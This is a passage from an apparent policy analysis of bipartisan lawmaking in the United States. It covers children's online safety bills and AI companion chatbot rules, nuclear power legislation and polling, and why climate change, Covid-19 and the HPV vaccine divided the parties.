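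Conservative critics were more worried that the FTC, under a Democratic president, would press platforms to hide posts that opposed abortion or expressed other conservative opinions. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether platforms would have to keep news about climate change from teenagers because it made them anxious. The sponsors' concession on enforcement did not reassure these critics.

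The Senate passed the bill on July 30, 2024. Only Paul, Utah Republican Mike Lee and Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden voted no, so the party gap was under three points. A House committee approved a weaker version in September, but Speaker Mike Johnson never scheduled a floor vote, and the bill lapsed in January 2025. As with genetic privacy, a few House leaders could stop a bill that almost every senator supported, so the party gap in the Senate did not predict the outcome.

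### Why the Take It Down Act passed

The Take It Down Act, from Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, became law on May 19, 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2.

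| | Kids Online Safety Act (2024 Senate version) | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A list that included depression, anxiety and compulsive use | Intimate images published without consent |
| Company's duty | Take reasonable care in design | Remove a reported image within 48 hours |
| How officials would identify a violation | By judging whether the design was careful enough | By checking the image, the request and the time |
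| Result | Passed the Senate, no House vote | Became law |

Hardly anyone defends publishing these images, so legislators did not have to debate which opinions the law might suppress. A victim could point to the image without anyone having to prove that it had caused an illness. The duty was specific enough for companies to know when they had complied, and Meta, Google and Snap endorsed the bill. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, which helped win Republican support, and Democrats would have gained little by opposing it.

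The Take It Down Act still has critics among civil-liberties groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that platforms would remove lawful images, such as news photographs or consensual pornography, because the 48-hour removal deadline leaves little time to check a complaint. Unlike copyright law, the act does not penalize people who knowingly make false removal requests, and it does not let the person who posted the material respond. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make sharing intimate images without consent a crime, opposed the removal rules for similar reasons. President Trump reinforced fears of selective enforcement in a March 2025 speech to Congress, when he said he would use the bill for himself too because nobody was treated worse online.

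A related bill on the same harm has stalled over a different remedy, which would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Targeting a narrow harm evidently isn't enough to get a bill through both chambers.

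### Two versions of one bill

In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, on a party-line vote. Democrats objected to its privacy provisions and its preemption of state laws. In June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed to add privacy protections and to let states keep stricter laws. The House then passed the package 267 to 117 (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). That was only 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority required under suspension of the rules.

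The House package includes a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Platforms would instead need "reasonable policies" to address harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs. Most of these harms are already crimes, while the Senate bill also covers depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The House bill still includes strong default privacy settings, a block on private messages for children under 13, and age checks on pornographic websites, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026).

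A week before the vote, Blumenthal had called the revised House version "dead in the Senate," according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that on August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the version with a duty of care. Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent before the October recess, but Paul, who was also holding up the cyber information-sharing law, objected.

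Supporters could probably find 60 votes to overcome Paul's objection, but that would use scarce floor time on a bill the House might reject. Members of both chambers treat the duty of care as non-negotiable, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). In June, the White House offered to support KOSA if Congress also overrode state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, 2026). Both versions will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress reaches a deal first.

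The main split is now between the House and the Senate, with Republicans and Democrats on each side. This is more hopeful than a party-line fight because neither party would have to abandon its position for the bill to pass, but it has delayed the bill just as much.

### The points of division

| Question | Argument for | Argument against | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should platforms have a duty of care? | It makes companies design safer products | Companies will hide lawful speech to avoid penalties | Critics in both parties |
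| Should platforms verify ages? | They cannot protect children they cannot identify | Adults lose privacy and anonymity too | Mostly child-safety and civil-liberties groups |
| Should federal law override state laws? | Companies get one set of rules | States could no longer demand more | House Republicans and Democrats, before their June deal |
| Should individuals be able to sue? | Victims need not wait for a government agency | Companies face many costly cases | Victims' advocates and companies |
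| Should platforms be liable for users' posts? | Companies should answer for abuse they promote | They will remove anything risky | Critics and defenders in both parties |

Age verification is the hardest of these disputes to avoid, because any law that protects minors requires companies to work out who is a minor. The KIDS Act doesn't explicitly require social media companies to check ages. But in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online*, Mullin (2026) argues for the EFF that they would do so anyway for fear of liability, using driver's licenses, face scans or records of online activity. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, want to go further and ban social media accounts for anyone under 16. A House committee had already replaced a similar ban proposed by Houchin with a rule on parental consent for data use.

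Section 230 of a 1996 communications law generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress narrowed that protection in 2018 to let people sue platforms over sex trafficking. The Senate passed that law 97 to 2, with Paul and Wyden opposed. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, now want to let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Senators have included this proposal in an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed when Mollenkamp wrote in November.

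A right to sue may have little value if a company's terms of service require private arbitration for every dispute. Hawley and Durbin introduced a separate bill in November to stop companies from enforcing such terms against children harmed online. Hawley said that Roblox, a gaming platform, used such terms to keep child victims of sexual exploitation out of court. The company replied that its legal position on arbitration was not a measure of its safety record.

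### States, courts and juries

Republican and Democratic states have moved faster than Congress. In 2022, California passed a law on designing websites safely for children, with no votes against it. Florida's Republican legislature barred children under 14 from many social media platforms in 2024. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has persuaded federal judges to block many such state laws, including California's, on free-speech grounds.

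The Supreme Court has been more willing to accept age checks for pornography. In June 2025 it voted 6 to 3 to uphold a Texas law requiring them, reasoning that minors have no right to see such material and that the burden on adults was incidental. Two months later it let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks on social media while a lawsuit against the law continued. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, since most posts on social media are lawful for children to read.

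Lawyers have also found a way around Section 230 by suing over addictive features rather than particular posts. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood, and awarded $6 million. The verdict came a day after one in New Mexico, which a campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) called historic. The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the jury's verdict, and both companies appealed in July, according to KOGO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

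State attorneys general won much more in August, when Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion, about 8 percent of its 2025 revenue. Attorneys general from both parties had led the investigation, as they had in the opioid cases. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that Meta would also cap children's daily use, stop sending them notifications during school hours and strengthen its age checks. These terms are more specific than KOSA's duty of care, though they bind only one company. The states obtained them while the dispute in Congress remained unresolved.

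The lawsuits have also made the federal bill more important. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, warned that the House version could shield companies in court. If federal law required only reasonable policies, a company could point to its policies when a parent claimed its product was dangerous.

### Does social media cause teenage distress?

The share of American high school students who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28 percent in 2011 to 42 percent in 2021, then fell to 40 percent in 2023, according to the CDC. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise social media caused.

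Some of the best evidence that social media does harm comes from Facebook's early years. Facebook opened to one college after another between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had it with changes at colleges that didn't yet. They reported in 2022 that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. If 10 percent of students had severe symptoms beforehand, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 11.6 percent.

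In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reached a more skeptical conclusion from surveys of 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. They analyzed the data in thousands of reasonable ways because earlier researchers' methods had given very different answers. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so a teenager whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.06 standard deviations below average.

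The two estimates are closer than the public argument suggests, though they measure different things. The Facebook study is better evidence of cause and effect, but it examined college students before most people had smartphones. The later study covered the right age group, but some of its analyses combined social media with television and games, and it could not establish whether technology made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers used more of it. Neither study shows that social media explains most of the rise in distress.

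The parties agreed to act on children's online safety even though experts disagreed, which suggests that bipartisan support doesn't require trusted experts. But the disagreement probably makes the duty of care harder to pass, because the duty relies on companies being able to identify which designs cause depression. The Take It Down Act did not depend on any such finding.

### Chatbots and minors

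In September 2025 parents told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley that their children had died by suicide after long conversations with AI chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had become attached to a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities, and Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son had used ChatGPT. Both families had sued.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act the following month. It would bar companies from offering anyone under 18 an AI companion, meaning a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, romance or therapy. Companies would have to verify users' ages rather than accept a stated birth date, and chatbots would have to disclose regularly that they are not human. A company that knowingly or recklessly offered minors a chatbot that solicited sexual conduct or encouraged suicide could be fined up to $100,000. The day after the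 senators introduced the bill, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors. Congress has not enacted the bill, which will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

Other pairs of senators have proposed less sweeping rules. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on safety, privacy and parental controls in June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic exchanges with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The House's KIDS Act also contains chatbot safeguards. In August, the Senate Commerce Committee approved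 chatbot protections as part of the four proposals described in Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

States are also ahead of the federal government in regulating companion chatbots. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed safety rules for them but vetoed a stricter bill that he feared would amount to a ban for minors. New York's legislature unanimously passed a ban on companion chatbots for minors in June 2026, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

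State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for a technology policy think tank. Ambrose argues that many of these bills copy measures that failed on social media, such as age verification and bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

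Companies have mostly tried to shape these bills rather than defeat them. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are seeking definitions that would exempt some of their main products. A ban that covers only chatbots marketed as companions could miss a general assistant that a lonely teenager uses in the same way, as Raine's son used ChatGPT. A broader definition would cover software that millions of students use for homework, and would probably reduce support for the bills.

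## How did nuclear power gain support from both parties?

Democrats and Republicans split over nuclear power in the late 1970s, but in December 2018 the House voted 361 to 10 for a law to help companies license new reactors. Lawmakers supported it for different reasons, and Democratic lawmakers were much more enthusiastic than their voters.

### An early consensus breaks down

After the Second World War, both parties wanted civilian uses for atomic energy. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors, and in 1957 it capped their liability for accidents. The parties argued about whether the government or private utilities should build the plants. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both chambers and both parties, controlled nearly all nuclear legislation. It has inspired a proposal for a joint committee on AI.

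The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics doubted that one agency could do both, and in 1974 Congress gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Public attention then broke up the small group that had made nuclear policy, as it had with pesticides. Nuclear power is one of Baumgartner and Jones's main examples of this pattern.

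In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation but frightened the public. In their 1980 platform, Democrats promised to retire nuclear plants as alternatives became available, while Ronald Reagan wanted to build more. Rising costs had led utilities to cancel many reactor orders before the accident, so the accident alone did not end the building boom.

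The parties also fought over nuclear waste. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate for a permanent underground storage site. In 2002 the Senate voted 60 to 39 to move ahead despite Nevada's objection, with most Republicans in favor and most Democrats opposed. Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat who later became Senate majority leader, worked to cut the project's funding, and the Obama administration halted it in 2010.

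But Nevada's Republicans opposed the site too. In 2018 the House voted 340 to 72 to revive it, so even if every no vote came from a Democrat, most House Democrats who voted were in favor. The dispute divided Nevada from the states that wanted to get rid of their waste at least as much as it divided the parties.

### Different reasons to build the same reactors

Nuclear power gained support from both parties when Democrats changed position; Republicans had mostly favored it all along. John Kerry, then a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, led a successful effort to cancel an advanced reactor program in 1994. In 2023, as President Biden's climate envoy, he promoted an international pledge to triple nuclear capacity by 2050. In 2016, Gavin Newsom supported closing Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant, but in 2022, as governor, he persuaded the legislature to keep it open.

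Many Democrats supported nuclear power mainly because of climate change, since a running reactor emits no carbon dioxide. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA)* collects senators' comments on the 2018 bill. Democrats Tom Carper and Sheldon Whitehouse stressed the climate. Republican Deb Fischer of Nebraska mentioned affordable electricity, and Republican Mike Crapo of Idaho pointed to reactor research at his state's national laboratory. John Barrasso, the bill's Republican sponsor, praised nuclear power for creating jobs but also called it critical for reducing carbon emissions.

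Jobs mattered most where plants were about to close. A single plant can employ hundreds of people and pay much of its county's property tax. In the 2010s cheap natural gas made many older reactors unprofitable, and New York and Illinois began subsidizing theirs in 2016.

Foreign competition gave both parties another reason to support nuclear power. Russia supplied about a quarter of the enriched uranium that American reactors used, and China was building more reactors than any other country. Two years after Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress banned imports of Russian uranium without a roll-call vote in either chamber.

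Data centers' demand for electricity later gave technology companies a stake in nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from a reactor to be restarted at Three Mile Island, next to the one that had melted down. Data centers have since become controversial themselves.

### The licensing laws

The 2018 bill, known as NEIMA, became law in January 2019. It told the NRC to set milestones for its licensing decisions, explain its fees more clearly and write new rules for advanced reactors, because the existing rules assumed large, water-cooled plants. The Senate passed it by voice vote, and the House passed it under suspension of the rules, according to ProPublica.

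The ADVANCE Act of 2024 went further by cutting licensing fees for advanced reactors, creating prizes for the first companies to deploy them and helping the NRC hire specialists. It also required the agency to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. A critic quoted in NationofChange's *Biden signs ADVANCE Act to boost nuclear power amid controversy over safety* (2024) objected that the NRC would have to consider the industry's health in everything it did.

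The House passed the ADVANCE Act 393 to 13 and the Senate passed it 88 to 2. Congress had attached it to a bill on fire department grants, according to Sidley's *Environmental Update* (2024), which makes the totals harder to interpret. But the House had passed a similar standalone nuclear bill 365 to 36 a few months earlier. Beyond Nuclear's *U.S. Senate passes pro-nuclear ADVANCE Act, 88 to 2* names the two senators who voted no as Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. The gap between the parties in the Senate vote was therefore under five points.

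### Subsidies that survived a change of majority

The parties voted differently on subsidies. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which created tax credits for nuclear power and other clean energy, without any Republican votes. Existing reactors could claim up to $15 for each megawatt-hour they sold, but the credit shrank as their revenue rose above $25 per megawatt-hour. At $35, the credit would be $7, so a large reactor producing 8 million megawatt-hours a year would receive $56 million.

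In July 2025 Republicans passed a party-line law that reduced Medicaid spending and cut many of the 2022 law's subsidies. It set early deadlines for new wind and solar farms but kept the credit for existing reactors through 2032. New reactors can still get the full credit for new clean power plants if construction starts by the end of 2033. An earlier House version would have set that deadline at the end of 2028. The 2025 law also added restrictions on companies with ties to countries such as China and Russia.

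Neither vote was bipartisan, but both majorities chose to subsidize nuclear power. Roll calls on large packages can understate or overstate how much the parties agree on a single provision.

### Did the party gap narrow?

Among voters, support rose in both parties, but the gap between them did not clearly narrow. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*, Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) and Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*

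| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build more nuclear plants? (Pew, 2020 to 2025) | 53% to 69% | 37% to 52% | 16 to 17 points |
| Should the government encourage nuclear power? (Pew, 2022 to 2026) | 42% to 54% | 32% to 38% | 10 to 16 points |
| Put more emphasis on nuclear power? (Gallup, 2021 to 2026) | Small rise, to 52% | 32% to 42% | Narrowed, to 10 points |
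| Use nuclear energy for electricity? (Gallup, 2023 to 2025) | 62% to 74% | 46% in 2025 | 28 points in 2025 |

Only the responses to the question about emphasis suggest a narrower gap. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people for that poll, so the true gap could easily be several points larger or smaller than 10. On the broader question of using nuclear energy, Gallup has found majority support among Democrats only four times since 1994, most recently in 2012.

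The parties differ less on nuclear power than on any other energy source in these polls, partly because Republicans have turned against wind and solar. The gap between the parties on wind was 59 points in Gallup's 2026 poll.

Measured support for nuclear power depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V* (2025), from the climate advocacy group ecoAmerica, 77 percent of both parties supported converting retired coal plants to nuclear power. But the question asked people to suppose that the new plants would be cleaner and more reliable. When Gallup asked about building a nuclear plant in the respondent's own area, 59 percent of Republicans favored it and 59 percent of Democrats opposed it.

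Democratic lawmakers came to support nuclear power before Democratic voters did. Congress passed the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act almost unanimously in 2018, but two years later only 37 percent of Democratic voters wanted more nuclear plants. Carmines and Stimson found that party leaders also changed before voters on race, although those leaders were moving apart rather than closer together. Democratic voters may have followed their leaders on nuclear power, or higher energy prices may have changed people's minds.

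Most voters also have weak opinions on nuclear power. Bisconti (2026), a pollster that specializes in nuclear energy, found that a majority only somewhat favored or somewhat opposed it. Democratic lawmakers could therefore change position without angering many supporters, but a serious accident might also easily change voters' minds.

### Disputes over safety since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders to expand nuclear power. In one of them, Executive Order 14300, he told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. In June Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the commission, which Congress had designed to be independent of the president.

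The NRC has since approved reactors faster. In 2026 it issued construction permits for three advanced reactor projects, in Wyoming, Tennessee and Texas. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the country's growing need for power requires quicker decisions (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under Obama, disagrees. She told August (2026, *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*) that the NRC was "no longer an independent regulator" and compared it to Japan's regulator before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011.

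Radiation limits are one point of conflict. The NRC caps workers' radiation doses and also requires companies to keep doses as far below the cap as is reasonably achievable. Under the second rule, a plant whose workers are already well under the cap should still install a cheap shield that would halve their exposure. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to replace that rule with fixed thresholds, which it said would still provide "adequate protection" of the public (Rowe, 2026, *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible*).

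In September, two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, asked Nieh to justify the proposal and the wider rewrite of 47 regulations. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they also said they supported an efficient regulator and the safe deployment of nuclear energy.

House Democrats had similar concerns about a Republican bill to let the NRC's independent committee of safety experts review fewer applications. Portuondo (2026) reported in *House Republicans tee up vote on nuclear bills* that they warned it could sideline the experts. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, would support nuclear bills only if the NRC and the Energy Department were open about their safety rules.

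In November the House passed that bill and five others, including a Democratic proposal to make the Energy Department publish its decisions on reactors within 24 hours, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. Another bill would simplify licensing for some plants that recycle used nuclear fuel. President Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, halted commercial recycling in 1977 because it could produce plutonium for weapons. Keith (2026) reported in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* that the new bill, which covers only methods that do not isolate plutonium, passed 397 to 2.

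Nuclear measures attract more opposition when Congress combines them with other energy policies. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a law to speed up permits for infrastructure, including gas pipelines. August reports that, according to ClearPath, a conservative clean-energy group, the law contains some of the nuclear bills. Trump called the law bipartisan, but most Democrats who voted on it in either chamber opposed it, according to *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026). Environmental groups objected to its limits on environmental reviews and lawsuits.

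Cost and waste may hold back nuclear power more than either party does. The two newest reactors in Georgia cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and opened seven years late. Jacopo Buongiorno, a nuclear engineer at MIT, told August that licensing was not the bottleneck at the moment. He pointed to parts, fuel and construction management. The country still has no permanent site for its nuclear waste, and the government has paid utilities more than $10 billion because it failed to collect their waste.

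### Promoting a technology and restricting one

The parties have mostly agreed on promoting nuclear power rather than restricting it. One reactor can reduce emissions, employ people in a small town and power a data center, so supporters don't have to agree on why they want it. The industry lobbies for laws that promote nuclear power, and much of the cost falls on taxpayers who hardly notice it.

People who want to restrict a technology for different reasons may not want the same rule. Suppose one senator wants to limit a new kind of software because it could replace office workers, and another because it could help terrorists. A rule that covers a few dangerous uses would be enough for the second senator but would do nothing for the first, who needs a rule that covers ordinary business products. If the second senator backed that broader rule, he might lose the support of businesses. The companies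 would probably oppose both rules.

Members of both parties in Congress have sometimes voted to restrict technologies, such as coal-burning power plants and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the utilities that burned coal received free pollution allowances, and DuPont expected to sell substitutes for the chemicals. The nuclear laws required the industry to give up very little, so they are weak evidence that the parties could agree on limits that companies oppose.

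Support for promoting a technology can make it harder to regulate. The early consensus put one agency in charge of both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and Congress took twenty years to separate the two jobs. In the ADVANCE Act, Congress kept them separate but asked the safety regulator not to hinder the industry more than necessary. Democrats who voted for faster licensing are now trying to decide how much safety review they would give up for it.

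## Do the proposed conditions separate these issues from those that split?

Climate change, Covid-19 and the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine all divided Americans, though each began with some of the seven conditions supposed to favor agreement. A condition that was as common in these cases as in the eight earlier ones cannot explain much about why some issues split Americans and others did not.

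### Climate change before the split

In August 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect." The Los Angeles Times reported that he called for action on acid rain in the same speech. His Democratic opponent, Michael Dukakis, also promised an aggressive approach to climate change, according to Time.

Bush kept his promise on acid rain, but observers told E&E News that his administration worked against meaningful climate policy from the start. Washington Monthly's *Beating Around the Bush Part II* compares his approach to climate with his decision to support a fund that would help poorer countries pay for substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals. American chemical companies expected to sell those substitutes and had urged him to support the fund. Secretary of State James Baker had warned him that resisting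 it was complicating relations with Europe. Bush's aides said neither factor was present for global warming.

In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, and Robert Byrd, the West Virginia Democrat who had fought acid rain controls. It opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy, or that would limit emissions in rich countries without also setting limits for developing ones. The vote showed no gap between the parties, but the senators had agreed only on what to reject, and not on any measure that would reduce emissions. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists among the yes votes both John Kerry, later President Biden's climate envoy, and James Inhofe, who later called global warming a hoax.

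That December, negotiators in Kyoto, Japan, completed a treaty that bound only industrial countries. President Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the treaty, citing the 95–0 vote.

### How the voters divided

The Clinton administration campaigned for the treaty in the fall of 1997. *American Opinion on Global Warming* (Krosnick, Visser and Holbrook, 1998) compared national surveys from before and after the campaign. Most Americans believed in global warming and wanted to combat it both times, but their views became more politicized even though the overall numbers stayed stable.

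The gap then grew for two decades. According to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans blamed human pollution for rising temperatures in 2001. In March 2026, 90 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans did, widening the gap from 20 points to 62. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) found a gap of 54 points in the same month. Pew also let people answer that they were unsure or saw no solid evidence of warming, which probably explains its lower percentages in both parties. The gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016.

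As with race, members of Congress divided on the environment before voters did. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) tracks congressional votes on environmental bills from 1970. Republicans were at first only modestly less supportive than Democrats, but by 2015 they opposed such bills almost unanimously.

### Which leaders were Republicans hearing?

*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) tested whether Republicans turned against climate science because Democratic politicians were speaking up for it. This differs from a common explanation, that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks spread the doubt among Republicans.

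The researchers combined nearly 200 polls into a yearly measure of climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014 and a quarterly one starting in 2001. They used software to track messages from each party's politicians in climate news over the same years, then checked which changed first. Messages from Democrats tended to increase before Republican skepticism did.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced* reports that Democratic leaders at times appeared in more than half of all climate news stories, and that at least 90 percent of their messages since the 1990s supported climate science or climate policy. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, appeared in more than half of Fox News's climate stories in 2007, the year after his climate documentary came out. Republican leaders appeared less and less after 2001, and during George W. Bush's presidency, under 20 percent of their messages cast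 doubt on the science. Republican voters therefore got a clear message from the other party and a muddled one from their own.

Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science then expressed more skepticism about it.

The experiment is the better evidence of cause, but it measured only an immediate reaction. The poll analysis cannot rule out that something else, such as a proposed law, led Democrats to speak and Republicans to object. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that the party cues in everyday news barely changed most people's views on policy, which is evidence against a large effect. Years of repetition might have a larger effect than the few stories in an experiment, though nobody has shown that.

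*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler 2017) supports the broader claim that leaders matter. Conservatives who followed the news more were more skeptical of climate change, but following the news had no effect on their doubts about evolution. Pew's 2026 figures show a similar pattern for education. Among Democrats, 90 percent of those with a postgraduate degree said humans were the main cause of warming, compared with 63 percent of those with no more than a high school diploma. Among Republicans, about one in five said so at every level of education. If education is a rough guide to who follows politics, John Zaller would expect this pattern when leaders disagree.

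The companies may still have contributed to the partisan split. Climate deniers appeared in no more than a quarter of the news articles that Merkley and Stecula studied, but the industry's campaign could have influenced Republican politicians without reaching many voters.

### Covid-19 divided the parties within months

Congress's first response to Covid-19 was bipartisan. In March 2020 the Senate passed a relief package of about $2 trillion by 96 to 0. But voters had already begun to disagree about the danger. In a Pew survey in mid-March, 59 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans called the virus a major threat to the health of the population. By July the figures were 85 and 46 percent, and the gap had grown from 26 points to 39.

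President Trump had played down the virus, and in April he called on people to "liberate" three states with Democratic governors from their restrictions. The danger was also more visible in some places than in others. The first wave was worst in and around New York and other heavily Democratic cities, so people in many Republican areas were losing work before they had seen many deaths.

The partisan split over COVID-19 vaccines probably led to more deaths. In a 2023 study, Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz matched voter registrations to about 538,000 deaths in Florida and Ohio, and calculated the percentage by which each party's deaths exceeded the number expected from earlier years. The two parties' excess death rates were about the same until all adults were eligible for vaccines. From May to December 2021, the Republican rate was 7.7 percentage points higher. The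 researchers did not know who had been vaccinated, but the difference was larger in counties with low vaccination rates.

The vaccines had a Republican sponsor in Donald Trump. His administration had paid to speed up their development, and he recommended them to his supporters. Some of them booed him for it at an Alabama rally in August 2021, after more than a year of hearing other Republicans attack Covid measures.

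Trust in experts fell along with agreement between the parties. The Spokesman-Review reported on a later survey in which 90 percent of Democrats but only 65 percent of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, a far wider gap than before the pandemic. Most of that loss of trust came after the parties split, so it cannot be the main reason they split.

### Two vaccines, two routes

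Hepatitis B and HPV are both viruses that spread through sex and can cause cancer, but the vaccines against them had very different receptions in the United States. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) attributes the difference to how the public first heard of each vaccine.

State health boards added the hepatitis B vaccine to the shots that children need for school. Legislatures had delegated that decision to the boards, so there was no bill to fight over, and most parents heard about the vaccine from a pediatrician they had chosen. By the time of the HPV dispute, more than 90 percent of 13- and 14-year-olds had received the hepatitis B vaccine.

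Merck, which made the HPV vaccine Gardasil, took a faster route in 2006. It asked for expedited federal approval, which limited the vaccine to girls and women because only they were known to face a serious enough risk. It then paid for a campaign to have state legislatures require the shot, working with Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Merck also gave money to Rick Perry, the conservative Republican governor of Texas, who ordered the vaccine for schoolgirls. The Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone got a shot under it.

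Dozens of states considered requiring the vaccine in those years, but only Virginia's legislature passed a requirement that lasted, after Merck agreed to open a factory there. Groups on the religious right had promised not to oppose the vaccine itself as long as legislatures did not make it compulsory. In 2015 Rhode Island required it through the ordinary administrative process.

Experiments from the time of the dispute support this account. People who valued traditional gender roles and individual choice saw more risk in the HPV vaccine than egalitarians did, and balanced information pushed the two groups further apart. The researchers then attributed the arguments to fictional experts. The groups polarized more when each expert took the side that people with his apparent values would favor, but the difference between them disappeared when the experts took the opposite sides.

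The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only two vaccines, and they differed in more than their routes. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to child, so parents could think of it as something other than a sexual disease. A shot only for girls would probably have attracted headlines about promiscuity even if Merck had never lobbied anyone. The experiments grouped people by cultural values, not party, and in Texas Republicans were on both sides. The quiet route also did not protect the hepatitis B vaccine permanently. In December 2025 a federal advisory committee, whose members Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had chosen, voted to stop recommending it for every newborn.

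### The cases side by side

The scores below describe the situation when the parties took their positions. A remedy counts as acceptable if the skeptical party's usual allies had not objected to it in principle.

| Case | Result | No party owner | Harm to both parties' voters | Acceptable remedy | Divided or willing industry | Sponsor in skeptical party | Low salience | Trusted experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
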